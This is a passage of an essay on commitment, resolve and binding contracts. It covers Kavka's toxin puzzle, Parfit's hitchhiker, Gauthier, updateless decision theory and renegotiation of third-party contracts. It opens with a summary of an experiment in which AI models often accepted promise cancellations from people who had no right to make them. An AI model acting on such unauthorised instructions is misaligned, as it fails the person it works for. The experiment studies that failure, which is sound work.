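In the last experiment, the models kept their own ledger of promises. Without a release policy stating who could cancel a promise, the ledger nearly eliminated action on cancelled promises in four of the five models tested. But all five models also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them, in 42% to 85% of runs. Combining the ledger with the release policy worked better than either alone. With both, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

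The chats were scripted, in English, and mostly run once with the models' extended reasoning switched off, so the percentages may not hold in a real office. Before relying on the assistant's promise, someone in Alice's position should have a colleague try to cancel a request that only she is allowed to cancel.

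## Whether an agent's own resolve can bind it

Some agents have no creditor, penalty or locked door to hold them to a rule. They have only resolve, a settled intention to follow the rule, and they remain free to change course. Philosophers test resolve with cases in which an agent would gain a great deal by intending to do something and nothing by doing it.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) contains the best-known case. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. At midnight, a brain scanner that you trust will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You are paid for the intention alone, so you may change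 your mind once you have the money.

You would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so a commitment device would solve the problem if the billionaire's contract allowed one. You could promise to drink to someone who would never release you from the promise, sign a contract giving everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire a killer to come after you if you don't. The billionaire's contract rules out all such outside incentives, as well as tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or forgetting the main facts. A promise to yourself would help only if you took pride in never releasing yourself from one, and Kavka stipulates that you don't. You also can't persuade yourself that drinking brings the money, because a private investigator finds either that you are the first to get the offer or that past winners drank less often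 than past losers.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, lays out the reasoning in steps, which come to this:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will have won the money or not, and drinking cannot change that.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink.
3. You will have a substantial reason not to drink, namely the pain.
4. You know all this tonight.
5. You cannot intend to do something that you believe you will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
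6. So you cannot form the intention, and you cannot win the money.

The fifth step depends on what an intention is. Kavka thought intentions were dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so you cannot intend something just because you would be paid to, just as you cannot believe something just because you would like to. If an intention were a command you gave yourself, you could give the command at midnight and collect the money. Nor can you form the intention now while planning to change your mind after midnight, because someone who plans to change their mind does not have the intention. The reply that Levy calls arguably the most popular disputes the second step instead. Drinking will bring you nothing, but on this view you have a good reason to drink because it was rational to form the intention to do so.

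### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has the same timing. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver. He offers her a large reward to take him home, but he can pay only when they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying once he is home would be a pure loss, so he knows that he would not pay. She can tell, and he spends the night in the desert. Deciding to keep his promise would get him home, but Parfit argues that he cannot decide this, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

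Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* gives a later version with higher stakes. The stranded person will die without a lift, and the lift costs $1,000, which they would withdraw from a cash machine in town. The driver is Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying the tiny facial movements that reveal lies.

In both puzzles the agent receives a benefit because of what somebody concludes about its intentions, and chooses whether to drink or pay only once the benefit is safe. But the billionaire pays for the intention alone and doesn't care whether the agent drinks, whereas the driver wants the money and cares about the hitchhiker's intention only as a sign of whether he will pay. The hitchhiker is thus like a borrower whose lender would not find it worth going to court. If people follow a theory of rationality on which they should pour the toxin away, the billionaire loses nothing he wanted, but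 a hitchhiker who follows the same theory is left in the desert because the driver expects him not to pay.

### Judging an act by the plan it belongs to

The philosopher David Gauthier thought the advice was wrong in both cases. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) begins with two farmers. One has crops ready next week, and his neighbour's will be ready a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning the help after his own harvest. His neighbour knows this and leaves him to harvest alone.

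Gauthier concluded that people misunderstand their reasons if they judge each act only by its future consequences. In the test he proposed instead, someone deciding whether to keep a commitment compares how their life will go if they keep it with how it would have gone if they had made no commitment. They should keep it if the result is at least as good. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and they should do whatever is now best. Breaking the commitment would often be better still, but Gauthier leaves out that comparison because nobody can plan both to give a sincere assurance and to break it.

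The hitchhiker passes the test, since being home and $1,000 poorer is better than being stranded. So does someone who offers $100 for an object whose owner would have taken $50, provided the object is worth $100 to the buyer. If buyers paid only when their offer was the best they could have made, sellers would be unwise to deal with them. Drinking the toxin passes too, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier supports this by imagining that you could prove your intention to the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. The money would be worth the misery, and making up your mind to drink would earn the same money without the night on the couch.

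Threats usually fail the test. In the entry game, an incumbent that makes no threat gets 4 after entry. If it threatens to fight, fails to deter the entrant and then fights, it gets 1. It would have done better without the threat, so it should not carry the threat out, and a rational incumbent that knows this cannot make the threat sincerely. Gauthier admitted that this result undercut his earlier defence of the rationality of deterrence.

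Gauthier partly restored the case for carrying out failed threats by treating them as part of a general policy. A firm that retaliates against every competitor who cuts prices, for example, can judge the policy by whether it is better off with it than without it. Suppose the incumbent operates in ten markets and has a policy of fighting every entrant. If the policy deters eight of them, the incumbent earns 82 in total, even after fighting the other two, compared with 40 from accommodating all ten. With these payoffs, the policy must deter more than a third of entrants to be worthwhile. Gauthier still excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat once would lose more than the whole policy could gain.

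### Resolute choice and regret

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, a third response to changing preferences beyond Strotz's two. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even when a fresh comparison would favour something else. McClennen argues that a person's earlier and later selves can both gain from this, as two people can gain by keeping an agreement. Levy notes that McClennen regarded the toxin case as a coordination problem within one person. The later self who has to drink also has the million dollars, and neither self has had to pay for a couch and straps.

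The bargain between present and future selves is less even for the woman who keeps putting off a chore. If her resolve held, she would get the chore done without the trouble of a device. But when tomorrow comes, the plan will not yet have benefited her, and she will still judge that keeping to it leaves her worse off.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, argues that it is rational to keep an intention through a passing change of preference if, once the plan is over, you would be glad you kept it and would regret having given in. The day after the chore, her effort is over and the benefit counts in full as 10, so she will be glad she did it. The toxin case doesn't meet his condition, because nobody who already has the million would regret having poured the toxin away. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka about drinking it, and Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree.

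The no-regret condition doesn't bind the hitchhiker either if he cares only about himself, because he won't regret keeping the $1,000 once he is home. The condition helps people resist weakness of will when the reward for holding out comes at the end. It doesn't help someone who has already had the reward and must now do something in return, as most people who have made a promise to somebody else must.

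### Useful dispositions that lead to irrational acts

Parfit accepted that the hitchhiker would be better off if he were trustworthy, and that it would be rational for him to become so, but denied that this would make paying rational. In *Reasons and Persons* he describes a man whose children a robber threatens to shoot, one by one, unless the man opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber may well kill them all even if he gets the gold. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that no threat can move him. Taking the drug is the best thing he can do. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* adds that the robber saw him take it and needs no further proof that he is insane. If the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, the burning does no good. Parfit thought this side effect of a useful state of mind was plainly irrational.

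Another of his cases challenges Gauthier's appeal to past benefits. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb, so the other makes himself disposed to ignore threats. This disposition once saves his life. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so he would soon be free if he gave way. His disposition has been good for him overall, since he would already be dead without it. If he followed a rule of acting on any disposition with a good record, he would refuse and die.

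Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still useful. That saves the man with the coconut, but it also releases the hitchhiker from his promise. Being trustworthy was useful to the hitchhiker when he was asking for a lift, but once he is home he would do better to stop being trustworthy for long enough to break the promise.

Levy makes a more formal criticism. Gauthier judges a course of action by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Levy argues that we should judge drinking in the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, which makes not drinking the better choice. Gauthier needs to explain why each part of a rational plan is itself rational, and Levy finds no such explanation in his work.

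Gauthier's best answer is that a theory is defective if people who follow it perfectly must expect to do worse by its own standard. Parfit replied that the benefits of believing something do not make it true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, bow ties would still have nothing to do with rationality. Parfit and Levy seem to have the stronger argument about what "rational" ordinarily means. But the driver in the desert only wants to know whether she will be paid. Parfit conceded that people who think it irrational to keep a promise when doing so would leave them worse off may need habits, hypnosis or drugs to become trustworthy, whereas people who accept Gauthier's theory may be able to simply decide to keep their word. A hitchhiker who believed Gauthier could therefore be more likely to pay, even if Gauthier was wrong.

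### Following the policy one would have chosen

Some decision theorists avoid this argument by changing what the agent chooses. Arbital compares how several theories apply to the hitchhiker. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Once the hitchhiker is in town, refusing to pay can't put him back in the desert, so he would refuse. He knows this at the roadside, so he can't honestly say he will pay, and he dies. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. In town he can already see that he has survived, so paying would bring no further good news. He would again refuse to pay, so he dies under this theory as well.

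An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to choose before it learned where it was. A policy assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. Here the best policy includes paying on arrival in town, because a person with that policy gets the lift. The agent doesn't recalculate when it sees the town. Arbital also describes timeless decision theory, which reaches the same result by different reasoning. Under that theory, the agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that the driver has in effect already read, and concludes that if the output were "refuse", the agent would have died in the desert.

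A policy of paying can benefit the hitchhiker even if the driver is only slightly better than chance at judging who will pay. Suppose the hitchhiker values his life at $1,000,000, the fare is $1,000, and the driver believes 51% of people who would pay and 50% of people who wouldn't. A policy of paying is worth 0.51 × $999,000, or $509,490, while a policy of refusing is worth 0.50 × $1,000,000, or $500,000. The difference is $9,490, almost ten times the fare.

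The updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen earlier, whether or not it actually made a resolution then. It also keeps some commitments that Gauthier would let it break, as one of his own examples shows. A farmer with early crops can harvest alone and get 5, or accept his neighbour's help and return it later. If he returns it, he ends up with 8 if he is lucky, which has a probability of 0.8, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6.4. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. A promise to return the help only if he is lucky would be worth 8 to her, so she would accept only an unconditional promise. By Gauthier's test for a single assurance, the farmer may break that promise if he is unlucky, because keeping it would leave him with 0, less than the 5 he would have got by harvesting alone. The neighbour foresees this, and both harvest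 alone. An updateless farmer would return the help even when unlucky, so he can make the promise and expect 6.4.

This firmness extends to threats. An updateless incumbent facing a single entrant would have chosen a policy of fighting if that policy had more than a one-in-three chance of deterring entry. The incumbent gets 10 if deterrence works and 1 if it fails and has to fight, which at those odds averages more than the 4 it would get by not fighting. If the entrant comes in anyway, the incumbent still fights. The updateless approach does not itself rule out apocalyptic threats, so misjudging such an agent can do both sides great harm. Parfit's objection also applies here, since an agent that can see it is safely in town knows that paying will do it no good.

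### When a cooperative disposition pays

Whether an agent benefits from being trustworthy also depends on who else is around and how well people can judge one another's dispositions. Gauthier worked this out in his earlier book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts, he started from a passage in *Leviathan* where Hobbes answers the Foole, a character who sees nothing unreasonable in breaking agreements when it is to one's advantage. Gauthier compared two types of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for itself at the time. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it takes to be similarly disposed, and otherwise looks after itself.

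Let each agent get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if they act separately. If one cooperates and the other takes advantage, the exploiter gets 3 and the victim 0. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guesswork but not perfectly. Three numbers then matter:

- *r* is the share of the population who are constrained maximizers.
- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
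- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one misreads it and is exploited.

A constrained maximizer expects 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* from a meeting with a random member of the population. It starts from the 1 it could get alone, gains 1 when it finds a partner and loses 1 when someone exploits it. A straightforward maximizer expects 1 + 2*rq*, because each successful deception brings it 2 more than acting alone. The constrained maximizer does better if

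*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*

With other payoffs, *p*/*q* has to exceed [*g* + *l*(1 − *r*)/*r*]/*c*, where *g* is the gain from exploiting, *l* is the loss from being exploited, and *c* is the gain from cooperating, all relative to acting alone.

| Share constrained (*r*) | Mutual recognition (*p*) | Exploitation (*q*) | Constrained maximizer expects | Straightforward maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
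| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.58 | 1.48 |

Successful recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation when half the population is constrained, and more than six times as likely when only a fifth is. Even when almost everybody is constrained, it has to be more than twice as likely, because a good liar has many trusting people to exploit.

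The calculation takes *r* as given, which limits what it can prove. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argues that the calculation suits a single actor joining a population of people who simply follow rules. If two rational actors are each choosing a disposition, each one's best choice depends on the other's, and Franssen finds that both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

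### Satan's apple

The agents discussed so far all had to convince somebody else. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe an agent who ends up badly off on her own, with no change of taste and no weakness of will. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, puts numbers on the case. Satan cuts an apple in half, then halves what remains, and so on without end. He offers Eve the pieces one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. She can safely take any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, which is a loss of 10 to her.

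Eve is sure that taking or refusing one piece will not affect whether she takes the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, refusing this one will not save her. If she is going to take only finitely many others, this one is harmless. Either way, she gains by taking it. The same holds for every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10, or −9. Refusing every piece would have left her with 0, and stopping after the first million would have left her with almost 1.

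She might plan to stop after a million pieces. But if she can revise the plan, then after the millionth piece, taking the next one can only benefit her. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that revisable plans do not help her at all. Even a fairly strong binding could fail. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece, she would be virtually certain to slip infinitely often.

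Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Eve suffers because she lacks the power to bind herself, and that lacking this power is not irrational. Meacham rejects the general principle behind this defence, that a decision theory is not to blame for bad results that befall only agents who cannot bind themselves. He also distinguishes binding through an extra option, such as a button that fixes all Eve's later choices, from binding through the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. The button would save her, but willpower would not help if she follows standard decision theory at every step, because under that theory she should take the next piece, and willpower would only help her do so. To stop at a million, she would need a different view of what she has reason to do, such as Gauthier's or McClennen's.

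The trap requires infinitely many pieces, because Eve could safely eat all of any finite number. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her to someone caught in a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave the trader poorer. Such losses are usually a sign of muddled preferences, but Eve's preferences have no obvious defect, which casts doubt on that inference.

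### What resolve is worth to the other party

Eve would profit from a change of outlook even if nobody learned of it, but the hitchhiker would profit only if the driver noticed. Parfit observed that it may be best to seem trustworthy while remaining ready to break any promise one can break in secret. The case for real trustworthiness depends on people being unable to do this, and he thought cheap and accurate lie detectors might one day make that true of more people.

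The entry game shows how much detection matters. Suppose half of all incumbents have the resolve to fight and the entrant cannot tell which. The entrant puts the chance that this incumbent will give way at 1/2, above the threshold of 1/3, so it enters even when the incumbent has resolve. An incumbent with resolve then fights and gets 1, which is 3 less than the 4 that an incumbent without resolve gets by accommodating.

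Suppose the entrant has a test that is right 80% of the time about both kinds of incumbent. Only one in five of those that pass would give way, so the entrant stays out when the incumbent passes and enters when it fails. An incumbent with resolve then expects a payoff of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1, or 8.2, and one without it expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4, or 5.2. If the test were right only 60% of the time, two in five of those that passed would give way, and the entrant would enter regardless of the result.

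The test must also detect a disposition that will last. Kavka's scanner detects only what someone intends at midnight, which is all the billionaire pays for. A driver with the same scanner could learn that her passenger intends to pay and still not be paid if he changes his mind on the way into town. She needs evidence of what he will do at the cash machine, whether she gets it from his face or, if the passenger is an artificial agent, from its code.

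## Whether a third party would agree to lift the binding

An incumbent that lacks the resolve to fight, or cannot prove it, can sign a contract with an outsider. Suppose it agrees to pay a bank 5 if it accommodates an entrant. After entry, the incumbent would get 4 − 5 = −1 from accommodating and 1 from fighting, so it would fight. An entrant that knows about the contract, and believes nobody can change it, stays out. The incumbent earns 10 and pays the bank nothing. Any sum above 3, the incumbent's temptation, would have the same effect.

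The bank can now release the incumbent. The wife of Parfit's young Russian had a similar power, but she refused to use it out of loyalty to the man her husband had been. A bank is more likely to decide based on what it would get in return.

### Public contracts that nobody can change

Economists have studied two ways of binding oneself through an outsider. In strategic delegation, the committer hires an agent to make the decisions and pays the agent according to what happens. The incumbent's owners might, for example, hire a manager whose bonus depends on fighting every entrant. With a side contract, like the one with the bank, the committer still makes its own decisions but owes the outsider money if it breaks its commitment.

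Both methods work if the contract is public and fixed. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea to Schelling and treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device.

The economists James Brander and Tracy Lewis argued in 1986 that an ordinary loan can also commit a firm. Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992) explain the reasoning in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*. Two firms borrow, see each other's debts and then choose how much to produce. If a firm goes bankrupt, its lenders bear the further losses, so its shareholders choose output with only the good outcomes in mind. High output pays best in those outcomes, so an indebted firm produces more than a debt-free one would. A rival that sees the debt expects this and cuts its own output. A firm therefore gains at its rival's expense if only it can borrow, but if both can, both borrow, produce too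 much and earn less.

### Contracts that the other party cannot read

An entrant can rarely read the incumbent's contracts. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a contract outsiders cannot see has no commitment effect on Nash equilibrium outcomes if two conditions hold and everybody knows they hold. Some contract must solve the usual problems of getting an agent to serve the owner's interests, and the owner and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. The contract cannot influence a rival who doesn't know its terms, so the owner may as well have the agent do whatever is best for the owner. Katz thought the conditions would typically fail, in which case terms that the owner included only to motivate the agent or share risk might also commit the agent against rivals.

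Even where Katz's conditions hold, his result does not rule out commitment in games where one side moves first. In the entry game, the "stay out, fight" equilibrium fails backward induction only because the incumbent would not fight if the entrant came in. A fixed contract, even a secret one, ensures that it would. But there is also an equilibrium in which the entrant assumes there is no such contract and enters, so the incumbent has no reason to sign one.

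Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that the entrant's assumption would often be unreasonable if the entrant could see that the committer had hired somebody. In their example, a proposer makes a low or a high offer to a responder. A low offer, if accepted, gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder acting for herself would accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

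The responder can instead hire an agent under one of two contracts. The tough contract rewards the agent for rejecting low offers and accepting high ones, and the weak one rewards the agent for accepting any offer. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract. A low offer earns him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, and a high offer earns him $1 either way. He therefore makes the high offer if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is below one in five.

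Koçkesen and Ok point out that the responder has no reason to choose the weak contract, since she would be paying an agent to accept the $1 she could have accepted herself. If hiring the agent costs less than $4, the tough contract leaves her with more than $1, so a proposer who meets an agent should conclude that the contract is tough. Inferring a player's plans from a costly step already taken is called forward induction. It works here only if the hiring is visible and costly, and Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody renegotiates the contract after the game begins.

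### When both signatories can agree to a change

Suppose the entrant enters the market. If the bank insists on the contract, the incumbent fights and gets 1, and the bank gets nothing, because the 5 is due only if the incumbent accommodates. If the bank waives the 5 in return for 1.5, the incumbent accommodates and keeps 2.5, so each of them is 1.5 better off. Release creates a gain of 3, equal to the temptation, and any price between 0 and 3 splits it between them. The entrant foresees the deal, so it enters and gets 4.

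A larger penalty can keep the incumbent from breaking the contract on its own, but it would not keep the incumbent and the bank from agreeing to cancel it. If the incumbent owed the bank 500 for accommodating, it would still fight rather than pay, so the bank would still get nothing by refusing to cancel.

*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) argues that a contract with an outsider changes the result of a game by making the committer act against its own interests at some point that play is not expected to reach. If play reaches that point, the committer and the outsider can gain by rewriting the contract. So if nothing impedes renegotiation, only subgame-perfect outcomes remain possible, whether the contract is public or secret. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) reaches the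 same conclusion about an incumbent that signs a contract with its workers to keep an entrant out. The contract is useless if the incumbent and its workers have the same information.

Debt fails as a commitment in the same way. Fulghieri and Nagarajan let each firm in the Brander and Lewis model privately buy back its debt just before choosing its output. A firm would not do so earlier, because its rival would notice and produce more. At the last moment, both firms buy back all their debt and produce as much as they would without it. Lenders foresee this, so the price at which they buy the debt equals the price at which they will sell it back. If issuing debt costs anything and has no other benefit, neither firm issues it.

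The signatories might try to prevent this with a clause that forbids renegotiation. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) reports that courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses. It quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in a 1919 case that "those who make a contract, may unmake it", and that they can undo a clause forbidding change in the same way. This is Hobbes's argument about the sovereign, applied to two people acting together. Even if a court were willing to enforce the clause, somebody would have to bring the case, and neither the incumbent nor the bank would want to.

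An incumbent that builds a plant with low running costs avoids this problem because no third party can release it from that commitment. A contract needs some other obstacle to renegotiation. For example, if lawyers' fees and delay would cost the incumbent and the bank more than 3 between them, they would have no gain left to share.

### An outsider who cannot see what happened

Lack of information can keep a third party from agreeing to lift a binding. A bank may see what its borrower does but not what the borrower's rivals did first, so it may be unable to tell whether releasing the borrower is in the bank's interest.

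Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) illustrate this with another bargaining game in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, and credit Katz with first showing the result. If the responder accepts, a low offer gives the proposer 2 and the responder 1, while a high offer gives the proposer 1 and the responder 2. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The responder would like to commit to rejecting low offers.

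Suppose she takes out a kind of insurance with an outsider, who will pay her 1.5 if she rejects the offer and nothing if she accepts it. The outsider sees her answer but not the offer. She now rejects a low offer, because 1.5 is more than 1, and accepts a high one, because 2 is more than 1.5. The proposer therefore makes the high offer, and the outsider expects to pay nothing. Gerratana and Koçkesen's 2009 version uses a payment of 1, which leaves her indifferent between accepting and rejecting a low offer.

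If the proposer makes a low offer anyway, the responder and the outsider could both gain from cancelling the insurance. The outsider could pay her 1 to give it up. She would then accept the low offer and have 2 in total instead of 1.5, and the outsider would lose 1 instead of 1.5. But a responder with a high offer would make the same request, even though she would accept without the payment and the outsider would then lose nothing. The outsider expects high offers, so it refuses to pay. A responder with a low offer won't give up the insurance for less than 0.5, and the outsider would gain nothing by paying even that if the offer was high.

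The commitment holds only if the outsider never learns what the offer was. If the offer could later be proved in court, the responder could propose a payment that depended on the offer having been low. The outsider could safely agree, and the commitment would fail.

Ignorance doesn't help in Gerratana and Koçkesen's other example, a version of the battle of the sexes game. Two people want to meet but prefer different places. The first mover chooses a place, and the second mover sees this and then chooses where to go. Each gets 2 for meeting at their favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other place and 0 if they don't meet. The second mover would normally follow the first, so the first mover chooses his own favourite. The second mover would like to commit to going to her favourite whatever he chooses.

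The second mover could agree to pay an outsider 1.5 if she goes to the first mover's favourite place. If he goes there anyway, the contract makes her stay away, and she and the outsider both get nothing. She can then offer the outsider 0.5 to release her, join him and keep 0.5. The outsider gains 0.5 by agreeing, even without knowing where the first mover went, because the old contract would have paid it nothing in either case.

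The two examples differ because the outsider can base payments only on what it sees. In the bargaining game, the responder plans to reject one offer and accept the other, so the contract can set a different payment for each, and a release that would save the outsider money in one case would cost it money in the other. In the meeting game, the second mover plans to do the same thing whatever happens, so the outsider always receives the same amount and would gain from any release that pays it more. The incumbent's promise to fight every entrant has the same weakness.

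### A committer with private information

An incumbent can overcome the weakness if it knows something about itself that the third party does not. In Dewatripont's model, the incumbent signs a contract with a union, and an entrant sees the contract and decides whether to come in. The union can then propose new terms, but the incumbent may have since learned something about its business that the union doesn't know. Dewatripont found that, in that case, the contract can sustain more production after entry than would otherwise be profitable. The parties may be unable to agree on a cut in output, because new terms designed for one kind of incumbent would also attract another kind.

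Gerratana and Koçkesen analyse an entry game of this kind in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*. Suppose the familiar incumbent, which gets 1 from fighting and 4 from accommodating, is the low-cost type. A high-cost type gets −3 from fighting and 3 from accommodating, so its temptation to accommodate is 6. Only the incumbent knows its type. The incumbent owes the bank 4 if it accommodates.

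| What the incumbent does after entry | Low-cost incumbent | High-cost incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | 1 | −3 |
| Accommodates and pays the bank 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Buys its release for 2, then accommodates | 2 | 1 |

Without a release, a low-cost incumbent fights and pays the bank nothing, while a high-cost one accommodates and pays 4. When an incumbent offers 2 for its release, the bank therefore gains 2 if costs are low and loses 2 if they are high. A low-cost incumbent will never offer more than 3, so a bank that suspects high costs turns the offer down.

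The contract deters entry if the entrant puts the chance of low costs above 2/3, the usual threshold in this game. A seemingly stronger contract that made both types fight would give the bank nothing from either, so the bank would sell a release to anyone. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that a credible commitment has to make allowances for the worst cases. Their example is governments, which benefit most from higher inflation or a larger budget deficit when unemployment is high. A rule against either would have to allow for high unemployment.

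The bank's suspicion has to be quite strong, however. If three in four incumbents have low costs, and the bank thinks that either type is equally likely to ask for release, it expects to collect only 1 on average by refusing, so it should accept 2. The contract survives only if the bank treats the request as a sign of high costs. That inference is reasonable, because at any given price a high-cost incumbent gains 1 more from release than a low-cost one. But if the bank could name a price, it would do better to offer release to everybody for just under 3, unless it expected to collect more than 3 by refusing. If high-cost incumbents would pay 14 to avoid a price war, for instance, the contract could set the payment at 14, and the bank would collect 3.5 on average by refusing.

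Fulghieri and Nagarajan find that private information can also preserve part of a debt. In their model, one firm learns whether its prospects are good or poor before it buys back its debt, but its lenders don't. If it bought back all its debt in both cases, the lenders would demand a price based on average prospects, which is too much for the debt of a firm with poor ones. A firm with poor prospects therefore leaves some debt outstanding, which convinces the lenders that its prospects are poor and gets it a lower price. A firm with good prospects buys back everything. The rival can't see the buyback in time, but it knows some debt may remain, so it holds back its output. This benefits the firm even when its prospects are good and it has no debt left.

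A published contract may also differ from the one in force. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study two owners who each announce a contract with an agent and can then secretly renegotiate it. The agents have private information about themselves. An announcement can still matter, depending on whether an agent's action helps or harms the opposing owner and on strategic complementarity, where one agent doing more of something, such as raising prices, makes the other want to do more of it too. A published contract is therefore some evidence of how an agent will behave, but a rival also has to understand the market to interpret it.

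### Making it costly to propose a change

The obstacles so far come from information the parties happen to lack, but Attar and colleagues design a contract that creates private information on purpose. Suppose an employer pays a worker according to results so that she will work hard. Once she has done the work but before the results are in, both would prefer to replace the uncertain pay with a fixed salary, because she dislikes risk and he doesn't mind it. But if she expects this, she has no reason to work hard. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1990 that, with ordinary contracts, the employer therefore cannot be sure of getting high effort.

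Under Attar and colleagues' contract, a worker who receives a proposal to renegotiate can privately report it to the mechanism that runs the contract. The mechanism tosses a fair coin, shows only her the result, and either improves or worsens her terms under the original contract accordingly. She rejects the proposal if those terms have improved and accepts it if they have worsened. If the change is large enough, making a proposal costs the employer more on average than he could save, so he makes none, and she works hard.

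The result of the coin toss has to stay secret while the employer makes his proposal, or he could adjust the proposal to it, and it has to be provable when the original contract pays out. Attar and colleagues show that a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can meet both requirements with existing cryptographic tools and without a trusted third party. The scheme works because the worker profits from punishing the employer's proposal. The incumbent and its bank could use it only if one of them had a similar reason to punish the other for proposing a release.

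### Would the key-holder gain by saying yes?

Before relying on a contract with an outsider, one should ask whether the outsider would gain by agreeing to a release when the other party is tempted to back out. The bank would, because it earns nothing from the contract while the incumbent fights. The entrant can infer little about whether the bank would agree from its reputation for strictness in ordinary lending.

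A better key-holder is someone who would lose from the release. Suppose the incumbent signs the same contract with a large customer that would save 5 from the low prices of a price war. The incumbent can offer at most 3 for its release, so the customer refuses. In general, the two will agree to a release only if the bound party would gain more from it than the key-holder would lose. The Liberal Democrats were in a similar position to the customer while in coalition, since they could have lost their place in government in an early election.

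However, the entrant may be able to join the bargaining. Once in the market, it gets 4 if the incumbent accommodates and −2 if it fights, so it would pay up to 6 towards the release. If the customer would lose 5, the incumbent could pay it 3 and the entrant could pay it 2. The entrant would still make a profit of 2, so it would enter. If all three can make a deal, the binding keeps the entrant out only if the customer would lose more than 7, because the entrant would then have to pay more than the 4 it earns from accommodation.

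It also matters whether the third party can be paid. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite work by Bernard Bensaid and Robert Gary-Bobo showing that, in some games, a contract can commit the parties even if they can renegotiate it, provided they cannot transfer benefits to each other. In the entry game, a bank that could not accept payment would neither gain nor lose by releasing the incumbent, so a small favour or a wish to stay on good terms might persuade it.

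A binding can be harder to lift when many parties have to consent. When a firm buys back part of its debt, the rest becomes safer, so each lender would rather keep its share and let the others sell. Fulghieri and Nagarajan avoid this problem by assuming that the firm makes a single offer that lapses unless every lender accepts it. Each lender then has no reason to hold out, because its refusal would stop the deal. A rival should therefore check whether the firm could make such an offer before relying on the number of lenders to keep the debt in place.

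## What breaking the binding costs

Even if nobody will release the incumbent from its contract, it can still break the contract and pay the penalty. As with the bank's contract, the incumbent will fight only if the penalty is more than 3. In general, a committer that can pay to get out of a commitment will keep it if breaking it would lose more than it would gain. The table shows the outcome of the entry game for different penalties.

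| Penalty for accommodating | Incumbent's response to entry | Entrant's choice | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accommodates | enters | 4 |
| 2 | accommodates | enters | 2 |
| 2.9 | accommodates | enters | 1.1 |
| 3.1 | fights | stays out | 10 |
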